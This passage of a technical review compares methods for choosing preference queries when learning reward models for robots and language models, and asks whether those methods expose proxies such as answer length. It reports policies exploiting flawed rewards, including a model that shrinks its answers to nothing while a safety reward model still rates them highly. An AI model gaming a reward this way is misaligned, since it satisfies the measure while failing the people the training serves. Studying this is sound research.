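In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues keep the diagnosis but replace the new demonstrations with preference queries. The robot's beliefs about the reward weights start as a bell curve fitted to the demonstrations. The method then edits this curve:

- For features that the person controlled, it keeps what the demonstrations taught.
- For neglected features, it discards what the demonstrations taught and treats all weights as equally plausible.
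- For irrelevant features, it holds the weights close to zero, more tightly if the language model more consistently judged the feature irrelevant.

The robot then chooses comparisons by information gain. Suppose the demonstrations happened to pass close to a person, so that almost every plausible hypothesis favours being close. These hypotheses predict the same preference between two movements that differ only in that distance, so the robot would learn little by asking about them. After the reset, half of the hypotheses favour each movement, so the same comparison becomes one of the most informative. In effect, the reset restores hypotheses that misleading data had ruled out. Diversify and Disambiguate does something similar by training its heads to disagree.

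The simulations used two tasks, each with four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. In each case, the simulated demonstrator neglected one or two relevant features, and the 20 cases covered every such combination in both tasks. On average, the reset improved the score by 13.0% over standard information gain after 5 queries and by 11.3% after 10. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after 4 queries in a task where the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them.

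Another version left the misleading beliefs in place but chose queries to learn about the neglected features. It recovered the reward more slowly than the reset did, so asking about the right features wasn't enough on its own. Random queries were also slower than the reset. No test combined random queries with the reset beliefs, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the queries and how much from discarding bad evidence.

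In a demonstration with a real arm, random queries were good enough for one neglected feature but not for two others. The arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat, and the robot asked ten queries about the neglected feature. When that feature was the distance to the cat or the stove, random queries and standard information gain both led to movements that brought the knife closer to that object than the reset did. When it was whether the knife pointed at the cat, all the methods did about equally well. The recorded movements varied widely in where the knife pointed, so pairs that tested this were common. Few movements stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so pairs that taught the robot to balance the two were rarer. This fits the rule that targeting helps most when separating pairs are rare.

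### Telling people what to look at

Merker and colleagues also tell people which feature is in doubt and ask them to focus on it when comparing two movements. The robot then interprets each answer as if the person had considered only that feature.

This can make an answer more informative. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether someone wants it to pass closer or further away. The difference in distance is worth 2 points either way, and other features favour the closer movement by 2 points. The person would then choose the further movement 50% of the time if they prefer more distance and 2% of the time if they prefer less, so an answer provides about 0.26 bits. If they consider only the distance, those probabilities become 88% and 12%, and an answer provides about 0.47 bits. A pair that matched on all the other features would give the same result without an explanation, but the pool may not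 contain such a pair.

But such answers don't show how to balance the named feature against the rest. In simulations with one neglected feature, rewards learned from explained queries improved quickly and then got worse as the robot gave that feature too much weight. Merker and colleagues suggest widening people's attention again as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

In the user study, 12 people answered ten queries in each of two tasks under four conditions, covering every combination of with and without the reset and the explanation. The reset and the explanation each led to significantly better rewards, by similar amounts, and using both worked best. With an explanation, people found the queries easier, and their average workload rating fell from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. However, they didn't significantly prefer getting an explanation, and one participant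 was unsure how much priority to give the feature it named.

The study had no random queries, and the robot always had the correct diagnosis. The neglected feature also always mattered, which is not true of a proxy. If an engineer asked people to focus on length when comparing two answers, some might conclude that length was supposed to count, and their labels could then support the proxy the engineer wanted to rule out. It would be safer to show people the same separating pair without mentioning length.

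### What if the pool has no separating pair?

In Feeding, a learner could have searched the recorded movements for a long time without finding a useful one behind the person's head. One solution is to construct behaviour that nobody has recorded. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, do this with a method called ReQueST. It first learns a model of the environment from random behaviour. It then searches for an imagined behaviour τ that maximises

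J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is an acquisition function, p(τ) is the probability of the behaviour under the model of the environment, and λ sets how realistic the query must be. A simulated user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, though Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could be used instead.

ReQueST alternates between four acquisition functions. The first measures disagreement in an ensemble and is equivalent to the mutual information formula with three possible answers instead of two. The other three select behaviour with high predicted reward, behaviour with low predicted reward, and behaviour unlike anything labelled before.

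Searching for answers with high predicted reward can expose a proxy that every ensemble member shares, because the search doesn't require the members to disagree. If all the members had learned to reward length, the search would produce an extremely padded answer, and a person could reject it before any policy learned to write that way.

One test used a map with a goal in one corner and a trap near the opposite corner. During training the agent started near the goal, so it almost never came across the trap. In testing it started near the trap. Two other methods used questions only about places an agent had reached in training. They never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs ended in it. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

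Much of this advantage probably came from being able to ask about new places at all. When Reddy and colleagues let a random baseline ask about any position on the map, ReQueST still learned faster, but by a much smaller margin. Choosing the queries made a clearer difference in a car-racing game, where ReQueST significantly outperformed a baseline that asked about random imagined driving.

The best degree of realism for queries varied by task. On the map, ReQueST had to be able to construct impossible journeys, such as ones starting inside the trap, but in the racing game it did best with realistic driving. The tests used a simulated user, which never misreads a strange image, so they probably understate the problems that unrealistic queries would cause for people.

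### Choosing between reward functions

Another approach, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), constructs a few candidate reward functions, lets them produce the behaviour, and asks the designer of an AI system to choose between them. In the paper's example, Alice is designing an assistant that books flights. She wants cheap flights without stops and dislikes flying overnight, but has forgotten to mention the overnight flights. The best flight in her training data is a direct daytime one for $7. The assistant picks it whether or not its reward penalises overnight flights, so its choice doesn't reveal the omission.

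The method therefore offers Alice two rewards that ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Both are worse than the $7 flight, but when she chooses the second reward, the method learns that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. Hypotheses that rank the same option first can still rank the others differently, which matters when the best option is no longer available.

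Mindermann and colleagues choose the candidate rewards by information gain. They assume that a designer is more likely to pick a reward if the behaviour it produces is better under the true reward. In simulations with 20 features, actively chosen queries led to much better decisions in new environments than random ones. The advantage grew with the number of queries, probably because random queries seldom addressed the little uncertainty that was left.

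The learner's assumptions could mislead it, as with reward models that can't represent the intended reward. When the true reward depended on combinations of features as well as individual features, but the learner considered only weighted sums of individual features, it became confident in a reward that did badly in new environments.

The method can't learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. If the data contains no overnight flights, the assistant behaves the same way whatever weight it gives them. ReQueST similarly needs a generator that can produce the missing feature. In a test on handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, but Reddy and colleagues trained the image model on all ten digits. Otherwise, it might have been unable to draw 0 to 4. Constructing a separating pair also requires such a generator, but this is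 easier for text because language models can already write many kinds of answer.

### Changing one attribute of an answer

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method in which a language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance. The model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. The better version counts as preferred, so nobody has to label the pair.

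These edits require a good list of intended attributes, but nobody needs to know the proxy. However, correcting an error often makes an answer longer. If the reward gives a points for accuracy and b points for length, such an edit creates a reward gap of a + b, as in the 950 common pairs, so it can't separate accuracy from length.

Crome deals with this by pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them as a tie. Neither answer is accurate for the new question, so the gap is b alone, and training on the tie pushes b towards zero. This works for any feature that differs between the answers, even one that nobody has named. But the tie is an assumption, and the label is wrong if people would still prefer the clearer or more polite of two irrelevant answers.

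Srivastava and colleagues keep only the edited pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong. This filter resembles an acquisition function, except that the learner already has the label, so it can find confident mistakes, even ones that every member of a committee would make.

Crome raised the average accuracy of reward models built from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on RewardBench from 79.1% with ordinary training to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from questions about safety. On difficult chat questions, Crome scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%. With reward models that compared the two answers together instead of scoring each one, Crome raised average accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%.

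A more direct test changed the wording or format of the benchmark's questions and answers without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. The version of Crome that judged answers together was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Reward models trained on the edits without the tied pairs were less robust, as expected from the example with a and b.

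These results show that constructed pairs can make a reward model less sensitive to superficial features. The researchers didn't have people answer any of the new queries and didn't compare labelling budgets, so we can't tell from this work whether such pairs save human labels. An engineer could ask people to judge the edited pairs instead of assuming the answers, which would also test whether the language model's list matched what people wanted.

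### Did the learner know what to look for?

In all the tests with built-in proxies, the researchers knew the true reward, so they could tell whether a method had learned the wrong one. Several methods also received part of this knowledge. Merker and colleagues gave the robot a short list that included every relevant feature, and Mindermann and colleagues gave the learner the features from which the reward was built. Crome depends on a language model's list of what should matter.

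An engineer with a list of candidate proxies can look directly for pairs that separate them from the intended reward, so choosing queries by disagreement would be most valuable for proxies that nobody has thought of. Of these experiments, only Chen and colleagues' tested that case with comparisons and a random baseline. Their tasks used small grids and reliable simulated answers, and even there, selecting queries by information gain failed as often as selecting them at random until they combined it with ranking.

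## How many labels has it saved for language models?

Researchers training language models have reported needing up to ten times fewer labels, although other experiments found little or no benefit. The methods that saved labels often changed more than the choice of queries. Some also updated the policy while labels were still coming in, and others let the model label part of the data itself. Either change can save labels even if people compare random pairs.

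### From 200,000 labels to 20,000

The tenfold figure comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The simulated labeller is a reward model that the researchers built on a much larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback. It chooses between two answers with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes picks the answer it scores lower.

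The method works through prompts in batches of 64:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. For every pair, each of 100 committee members predicts the probability that the labeller will choose A.
3. The learner queries the pair on which these 100 predictions vary most.
4. It updates the reward model, the committee and the policy, then moves on to the next batch.

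The committee members share one backbone and one main head. Each member also has its own two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. The fixed networks make the members disagree at the start, and the trainable ones reduce this disagreement as labels arrive. Together, the small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

One prompt asked whether a comment about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The committee's predictions varied least when comparing the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most when comparing "positive" and "Neutral." A label on two answers with the same meaning can't show which sentiment is right. The committee hadn't been trained on any labels yet, so its disagreement reflected only how differently the backbone represented the two answers.

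After fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy did as well against the starting model as a policy trained offline on 200,000 labels. The simulated labeller that provided the training labels also judged these comparisons, on 1,000 new prompts, so they couldn't show whether the policy had learned a proxy that the labeller rewards.

### Online training or better queries?

In the offline baseline, the starting policy writes two random answers to every prompt. The researchers collect all the labels, fit the reward model and only then train the policy. The tenfold saving therefore comes from both updating the policy along the way and choosing queries.

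A third method in the paper separates the effect of training online from the effect of choosing pairs. Like the full method, it trains online and has the current policy write 16 answers, but it queries a random pair of them. The only other differences are that it has no committee and uses a simpler reward head, and a larger head didn't improve its results. Online training with random pairs did much better than offline training, and choosing the pairs improved the results further. The paper plots both gains but gives a number only for the two combined. An engineer who already trains online should expect less than a tenfold saving from switching to high-variance pairs.

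In online training, the policy learns from a signal equal to the predicted probability that one answer beats another, minus one half. With this signal alone, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse. Without the constant, the researchers had to stop training early or lower the learning rate, and both gave worse policies.

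The abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold saving, but this is an extrapolation. The researchers described each method's win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

and fitted a and b separately for each method. On these curves, the full method would achieve with a million labels what offline training would achieve with a billion. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts with one query each, so the offline curve extends at least 5,000 times beyond the data.

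The projection is also very sensitive to b. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 labels, it grows to about 1,000-fold at a million labels when the full method's b is 2.2 times that of offline training, but to about 70-fold when it is 1.5 times.

An earlier experiment from the same group shows the effect of query choice more clearly, because the language model stayed fixed. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used Gemini Nano to write 100 answers to each prompt and compared four ways of picking two of them. A reward model built on Gemini Pro supplied the labels. To measure progress, they used the learned reward to pick the best of many answers and compared that answer with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

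The best method was double Thompson sampling. It draws one reward model at random from those that are plausible given the labels and takes the answer that model scores highest. It then does the same with another reward model, drawing again if the two answers are the same. Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer labels than choosing pairs at random. It also beat infomax, which queries the pair with the highest variance in predicted choice, and a rule that favoured high-scoring answers without measuring uncertainty.

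Dwaracherla and colleagues explain that infomax can waste labels on answers already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling compares only answers that some plausible reward ranks first. If one sampled model rewarded accuracy and the other rewarded length, the method would compare the most accurate of the 100 answers with the longest. These are close to what a policy trained on each reward would produce. If both models rewarded length, they would tend to pick the same padded answer, and the method would have to draw again.

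*Efficient Exploration at Scale* still uses the infomax rule, possibly because its policy improves during training, so fewer of the 16 candidates are obviously poor.

### Variety among prompts and pairs

Both Google DeepMind experiments selected only the answers to compare, not the prompts. If prompts were also selected for uncertainty, a batch could contain dozens of nearly identical questions, because if the committee's predictions are uncertain for one request for a poem, they are probably uncertain for many others.

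*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) adds a diversity term, which was crucial for avoiding redundant queries. Its method, BAL-PM, favours pairs that have high epistemic uncertainty and also increase the entropy of the set of prompts chosen so far, which is high when the prompts are spread widely across the language model's feature space. BAL-PM substantially reduced the number of labels needed and did better than earlier Bayesian methods.

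The method depends heavily on the quality of the language model's features, and the paper leaves testing its effect on trained policies to future work. The diversity term applies only to prompts, so it could spread queries across cooking, history and law without ever showing people a flattering answer.

Shen and colleagues instead get variety from D-optimal design, which favours pairs that differ in many features. They apply it to the last hidden layer of a small reward network, treating the reward as a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. This needs one reward model rather than a committee.

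They tested eight ways of choosing pairs on two Anthropic datasets, with features from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Openly available reward models supplied the labels. In each round, the policy's answers to 500 random prompts gave 22,500 possible pairs. The two versions of D-optimal selection ranked new answers most accurately for a given number of labels, and their results varied least between runs. They did better still with smaller batches, since the reward network could learn from each batch before choosing the next. (Zhao and Jun's later test was less favourable to D-optimal selection.)

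Shen and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts. This usually improved efficiency under every selection rule and helped entropy-based selection most. The gain may come from having a larger and more varied set of possible pairs.

It is unclear whether people could compare answers to different prompts as easily as a reward model can. They would have to decide, for example, whether a recipe answers its request better than a history summary answers a different one. A reward model can always subtract one score from the other, but if it was trained only on comparisons within prompts, some of its choices across prompts would be arbitrary, because those comparisons don't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores.

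### Letting the model label the rest

Another way to save labels is to request one only when the model's prediction is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2025) first analyses this idea for a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. For each prompt, the learner picks one answer at random and another whose reward could plausibly be the highest. It requests a label only if its uncertainty about the gap between their rewards exceeds a threshold Γ.

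Suppose that rewards are at most 1, and that the best answer to any prompt leads every worse answer by at least Δ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the learner then needs at most

d² / Δ² labels

however many prompts arrive. Each label reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs, so the squared uncertainties of all the queried pairs can add up to only about d. Every queried pair contributes at least Γ² to this total, which limits the number of queries to about d/Γ². Ji and colleagues set Γ to about Δ/√d, and substituting this gives the bound.

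The limit can still be very high. They report that the smallest reward gap in UltraFeedback, a dataset of 62,000 comparisons, is 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, so Δ is 0.05. With 100 features, d²/Δ² is then 4 million.

Their practical method, ADPO, trains the policy with DPO and requests a label only when the reward gap implied by the policy is below a threshold. Otherwise it trains on the policy's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. The table shows results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. The score is the average over three benchmarks of reasoning and truthfulness.

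| Training | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all labels | 62,000 | 62.80 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 34,000 | 62.90 |
| ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 |

Without pseudo-labels, choosing queries appears to save almost half the labels. But training on 34,000 randomly chosen labels might have worked just as well, because ordinary DPO had nearly stopped improving after 15,000 to 30,000 labels, depending on the benchmark.

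With pseudo-labels, the average rose by 3 points, mostly because of a 7-point gain on the truthfulness benchmark. In conversations that GPT-4 graded, ADPO scored 7.20 out of 10, slightly below DPO's 7.41. It did better than DPO on the same test when both started from a version of Zephyr built on Gemma.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelling in a similar way for mathematics and physics problems. Its method, CoAct, writes eight solutions to each problem and prefers one with the most common final answer to one with the least common. Its confidence is the share of solutions that reach the most common answer. In each of four rounds, an outside labeller judges 300 pairs, and the model trains on its own labels for the confident cases that remain. It also writes new problems modelled on ones it has solved correctly. The outside labeller was GPT-5 with access to reference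 answers, standing in for people.

After 1,200 outside labels, CoAct brought Llama 3 8B to 43.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Random selection reached 34.6%. CoAct had already reached 37.6% after 600 labels, so it needed at most half as many as random selection. A version without the model's own labels and new problems shows how much of the improvement came from choosing pairs:

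| Test | Random pairs | Chosen pairs only | Full CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.6% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WebInstruct (physics) | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

Choosing pairs accounted for about a fifth of the improvement over random selection on GSM8K, none of it on MATH and about three-fifths on WebInstruct. The rest came from data that the outside labeller never saw.

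Xu and colleagues also derive how much such data should help. If N correct labels are combined with M model labels that have an error rate of ε, the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks by a factor of at least

√(1 + M(1 − 2ε)² / N)

A model label with a 25% chance of being wrong is therefore worth a quarter of a correct one. About 24% of ADPO's 44,000 pseudo-labels were wrong, so by this formula they were worth about 12,000 correct ones.

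The formula assumes random errors, but a proxy causes systematic ones. Suppose a model has learned from the pool of 1,000 pairs to reward length. It predicts a gap of 3 points on every pair, well above the threshold of 1.3 that ADPO used in the test with 16,000 labels. It would never query the 50 separating pairs and would label all of them incorrectly. Training on those labels would strengthen the proxy.

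CoAct has some protection against confident mistakes. It reserves part of each round's labels for problems on which the model's solutions agree but which lie far, in the model's feature space, from problems it is known to have solved correctly. By the last round, the model's preferred answer was wrong in 83% to 87% of these cases, far more often than in a random sample of confident cases. The same idea might help with proxies if the pairs on which a proxy fails are also unusual in the model's feature space.

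### Training on a tenth of the prompts

A method based on variance can also select cases the model is confident about. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) generate five answers to each prompt and use one reward model to predict the winner of every pair. They define preference variance as the average of (p − ½)², where p is the predicted probability that one answer beats the other, so it is larger when the predictions are more confident.

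Preference variance is different from the variance across a committee. If the reward model predicts 50% for every pair of answers, the preference variance is zero. If it predicts 95% or 5% for every pair, the variance is about 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.25. A committee whose members all made those same confident predictions would have no variance.

Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt's effect on the policy in one step of DPO is at most proportional to the cube root of its preference variance. Prompts whose answers are all about equally good therefore change the policy little. The result is only an upper limit, so a high variance doesn't guarantee a large effect.

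They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on either the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance or a random half, with labels from a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers, the models trained on the high-variance half scored 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher after a correction for answer length. The standard errors were typically 1 to 2 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but the high-variance half gave better results in all four comparisons.

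The paper's most striking result used UltraFeedback's original labels, which it describes as human annotations but which come from ratings by GPT-4. Llama won 37.0% of its comparisons when trained on the top 10% of prompts, and 36.4% when trained on all the data. This difference is smaller than the standard error, so the result is stronger evidence that most of the data were unnecessary than that the smaller set was better.

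The experiment didn't compare the selected prompts with a random 10%, so it doesn't show how much the selection contributed. The reward model that ranked the prompts had also learned from many earlier labels. If engineers had to collect those labels first, the total saving would be smaller.

### Did these tests check for proxies?

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Work | Base model | Labeller | Compared with | Result | Committee? |
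|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Gemma 9B | Reward model | Offline training on random pairs | Under 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 | Yes, 100 members |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano | Reward model | Random pairs | Far fewer labels for high win rates | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 3 8B | Reward models | Six other ways of choosing pairs | More accurate rankings from the same number of labels | No |
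| Ji and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | Existing labels | DPO on all labels | 16,000 labels instead of 62,000, with pseudo-labels | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4 ratings | DPO on all labels | Similar win rate with 10% of the prompts | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5 with reference answers | Random pairs | 43.6% instead of 34.6% on GSM8K with 1,200 labels | No |

BAL-PM also measures disagreement, using a Bayesian model. None of these experiments built in a known proxy and checked whether the chosen queries ruled it out. The closest check is the correction for length on AlpacaEval 2.0, which changes how some of the results look.

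Ji and colleagues compared ADPO with two other active methods. One of them, AE-DPO, measures uncertainty by how much the model's predictions vary under dropout, so it is a form of disagreement. The other, APL, uses predicted reward differences. These are the results for the version of Zephyr built on Gemma:

| Method | Labels | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
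| DPO on all labels | 6,751 | 10.7% | 3.7% | 9,064 |
| AE-DPO | 4,219 | 16.2% | 3.5% | 16,858 |
| APL | 3,456 | 11.6% | 2.7% | 17,474 |
| ADPO | 3,652 | 15.9% | 3.8% | 8,967 |

AE-DPO had a much higher ordinary win rate than training on all the data, and it used 38% fewer labels. But its answers were almost twice as long, and its advantage disappeared after correcting for length. AE-DPO's answers weren't always longer, and were slightly shorter than DPO's when both started from the original Zephyr.

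Length doesn't explain the result that Guo and colleagues obtained with 10% of the prompts. The advantage over training on all the data rose from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points after correction for length. But correcting for length wouldn't reveal a policy that had learned to flatter users or to sound more confident than it should.

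## Why does random selection often do as well?

In other experiments with language models, random pairs worked as well as carefully chosen ones, or better. These results don't all count against disagreement, because some of the query rules tested use a single model and don't measure disagreement. Others measure it but pick pairs that are poor examples for a policy to learn from.

### Asking where one model is confident

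Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed a way of choosing queries for DPO called APL. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a large batch of prompts at random. In one version, keep only the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning that the policy might answer them in many different ways.
2. Have the current policy write two answers to each prompt.
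3. Rank the pairs by the reward gap that the policy implies, with the largest gap first.
4. Label the top 128 pairs, and retrain the starting model with DPO on all the labels so far.

APL has no committee, so neither the entropy nor the gap shows whether two reward hypotheses would predict different choices. The entropy score is also a sum over the tokens of an answer, so it tends to favour prompts that call for long answers, which is a problem if length is the suspected proxy.

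Muldrew and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest gaps, which are the ones the model is most certain about, to find pairs on which it is confidently wrong. In DPO, the size of a training step is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. With a gap of 3 points, this probability is 95% if the model favored the rejected answer and 5% if it favored the other one. With a tie, it is always 50%. Large gaps therefore produce bigger steps than ties, on average, only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. The rule may also work simply because answers with a large predicted gap are more likely to differ in quality.

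The experiments used two models with about 800 million parameters each. One completed film reviews in a positive tone and the other summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and also judged the results. The table shows average win rates over nine runs, against the starting model for reviews and against summaries written by people for Reddit posts:

| Task and labels | Random | Entropy only | Largest gap only | Both |
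|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing the largest gaps raised the win rate by about 1 to 6 percentage points, while entropy alone did about as well as random selection. On reviews, the gap rule reached 82% with 256 labels and random selection reached 84% with 512, so the gap rule saved a little under half the labels. No rule had an advantage after the first 128 labels, as expected, because an untrained policy is identical to the starting model and every implied gap is zero.

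### A repeat with newer models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the version of APL that uses both entropy and gaps. They trained four newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. The six simulated labellers ranged from a small, older reward model called DeBERTa to GPT-5. The random baseline had the same labelling budget and also drew its pairs from the current policy's answers.

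APL had no consistent advantage over random selection, which had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and labeller. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations that used a GPT-5 model as the labeller, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Each average covers only three runs, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

APL also took about 20 times as long per cycle of querying and updating, 181 seconds compared with 9. That is hard to justify when a model supplies the labels, but three extra minutes of computing could cost little compared with an expert's time.

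APL helped most clearly when training was prone to collapse. Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the models' general abilities. When Gemma 2B learned harmlessness from a safety reward model called Beaver, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and not at all with APL. The standard deviation for random pairs was 15.9 points, about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce.

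One of the collapses shows that a win rate can be very misleading. As Gemma trained on Beaver's labels, its average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps, and to nothing after 500. Beaver still rated its output better than the starting model's more than 70% of the time, presumably because an empty answer can't be harmful.

APL's protection was not reliable. When Llama 3.2 3B learned to follow general instructions from DeBERTa's labels, accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 points with APL and rose by 1.1 with random pairs. In two other combinations, accuracy fell by more than 9 points with both methods.

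Oh and colleagues call APL an uncertainty-based method, but its second stage selects the pairs that the policy is most certain about. Their result is good evidence against this rule for models of up to 7 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence about committees, which they didn't test.

### Good for the reward model, bad for the policy

*ActiveUltraFeedback* includes a committee of 20 small reward heads. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters each write an answer. Each query rule then picks two of these answers. A large language model scores both from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring answer counts as preferred.

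InfoMax picks the pair with the widest confidence interval for the probability that one answer beats the other. Two new rules are designed to pick pairs whose answers differ greatly in quality instead. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible probability that one answer beats the other. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two plausible sets of rewards and compares the best answer under one with the worst under the other.

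To compare the resulting datasets, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each, once as a policy with DPO and once as a reward model. The policy score is the average of four benchmarks covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat. RewardBench 2 tests the reward model. All gains are relative to the starting model:

| Rule | Policy gain | RewardBench 2 gain | Average score of preferred and rejected answers |
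|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.5 and 3.6 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.7 and 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.9 and 4.6 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.8 and 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.7 and 2.1 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By these thresholds, InfoMax trained a clearly worse policy than random selection but a reward model about as good. On three other sets of prompts, it again trained worse policies. Its reward models were slightly better on two of those sets and clearly worse on the third.

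Excluding the chat benchmark changes the averages a lot but leaves the methods in the same order. Without it, the policy gains are 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random selection and 0.016 for InfoMax.

InfoMax did badly as a source of policy training data because it mostly picked answers from small, older models. The largest models almost always got near-perfect scores, so the committee's uncertainty about them was low. Its uncertainty was higher for small models because they sometimes wrote good answers but often failed.

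Comparing two weak answers can still improve a reward model. Suppose one answer contains a single factual error and a longer one contains three. If people choose the shorter answer, the label is evidence for "reward accuracy" over "reward length", which can help the reward model score better answers later. DPO, however, trains the policy directly on the two answers. It makes the answer with one error more probable relative to the answer with three, but provides no example of an answer without errors.

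Double Thompson sampling had the opposite problem. It found two excellent answers, but they differed so little that the policy learned little from the label. DRTS and DeltaUCB paired a good answer with a much worse one, which gave DPO a good example and a clear contrast. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained better policies than 60,000 random ones.

In standard RLHF, the policy learns from its own answers after the reward model has scored them, so weak answers in the labelled pairs should matter less than when the policy trains directly on those pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* trained every policy directly on the pairs, so it didn't test this. The disadvantage of random pairs also varied between direct methods. Replacing DPO with a related method called IPO raised the gain from random pairs from 0.046 to 0.123.

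The committee's uncertainty may also have contributed little to the success of the two new rules. A simpler rule always paired an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumed the larger model's answer was better. The rule needed no labels or committee, yet it raised the policy score by 0.137. It did badly at training reward models, gaining only 0.100.

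Choosing answers with a large quality gap also makes it harder to find separating pairs. Suppose the two sets of rewards that DRTS draws are "reward accuracy" and "reward length". It might then compare the most accurate answer with the shortest one. The most accurate answer should win under both hypotheses, so the label can't separate them. Double Thompson sampling would instead pick the most accurate answer and the longest, which do separate them. The versions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* draw each answer's reward separately, so the contrast is less sharp in practice. DRTS may therefore be worse at exposing a proxy, even though it trains the better policy on average.

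### Evidence from control tasks

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* includes a small test with real human labels. Six people each compared 100 random pairs of movements to teach a simulated ball where to go in a maze. Each query rule then used only 15 of the labels, chosen either from one person's 100 pairs or from all 600. The table shows how well the trained policies did, on a scale where training on the true reward gives 134.6:

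| Pool | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs, average of six people | 119.75 | 117.25 | 116.84 |
| 600 pairs, all six people | 122.5 | 122.6 | 103.6 |

Disagreement did slightly worse than random selection with the small pools and equally well with the large one. The paper's explanation is that choosing queries matters more when there are more pairs to choose from. In the same maze with simulated labels and a far larger pool, disagreement scored 86.4 and random selection 71.6, on a scale where the true reward gives 100. With the combined human labels, both methods' scores convert to about 87 on that scale. Disagreement did as well with human labels as with simulated ones, and its advantage disappeared because random selection did much better.

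With simulated labels, disagreement beat random selection on 14 of 16 tasks, although some of the differences were tiny. Many of those tasks are poor tests of the learned reward. On several, a policy trained with the same reward for every movement did as well as one trained with the true reward, because the training algorithm mostly imitated the recorded behaviour.

In these experiments, better reward models also didn't always lead to better policies. After ten rounds of queries, disagreement gave more accurate reward models than random selection on all six tasks where the researchers measured accuracy. On a task that involved directing merging traffic, accuracy was 88% with disagreement and 84% with random selection, but the policy scored 89 with disagreement and 110 with random selection. Changing the algorithm that trained the policy could also reverse the ranking of the two methods. On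 the easier of two mazes, disagreement scored 93.5 and random selection 78.2 with one algorithm, but with another, disagreement scored 54.8 and random selection 87.0.

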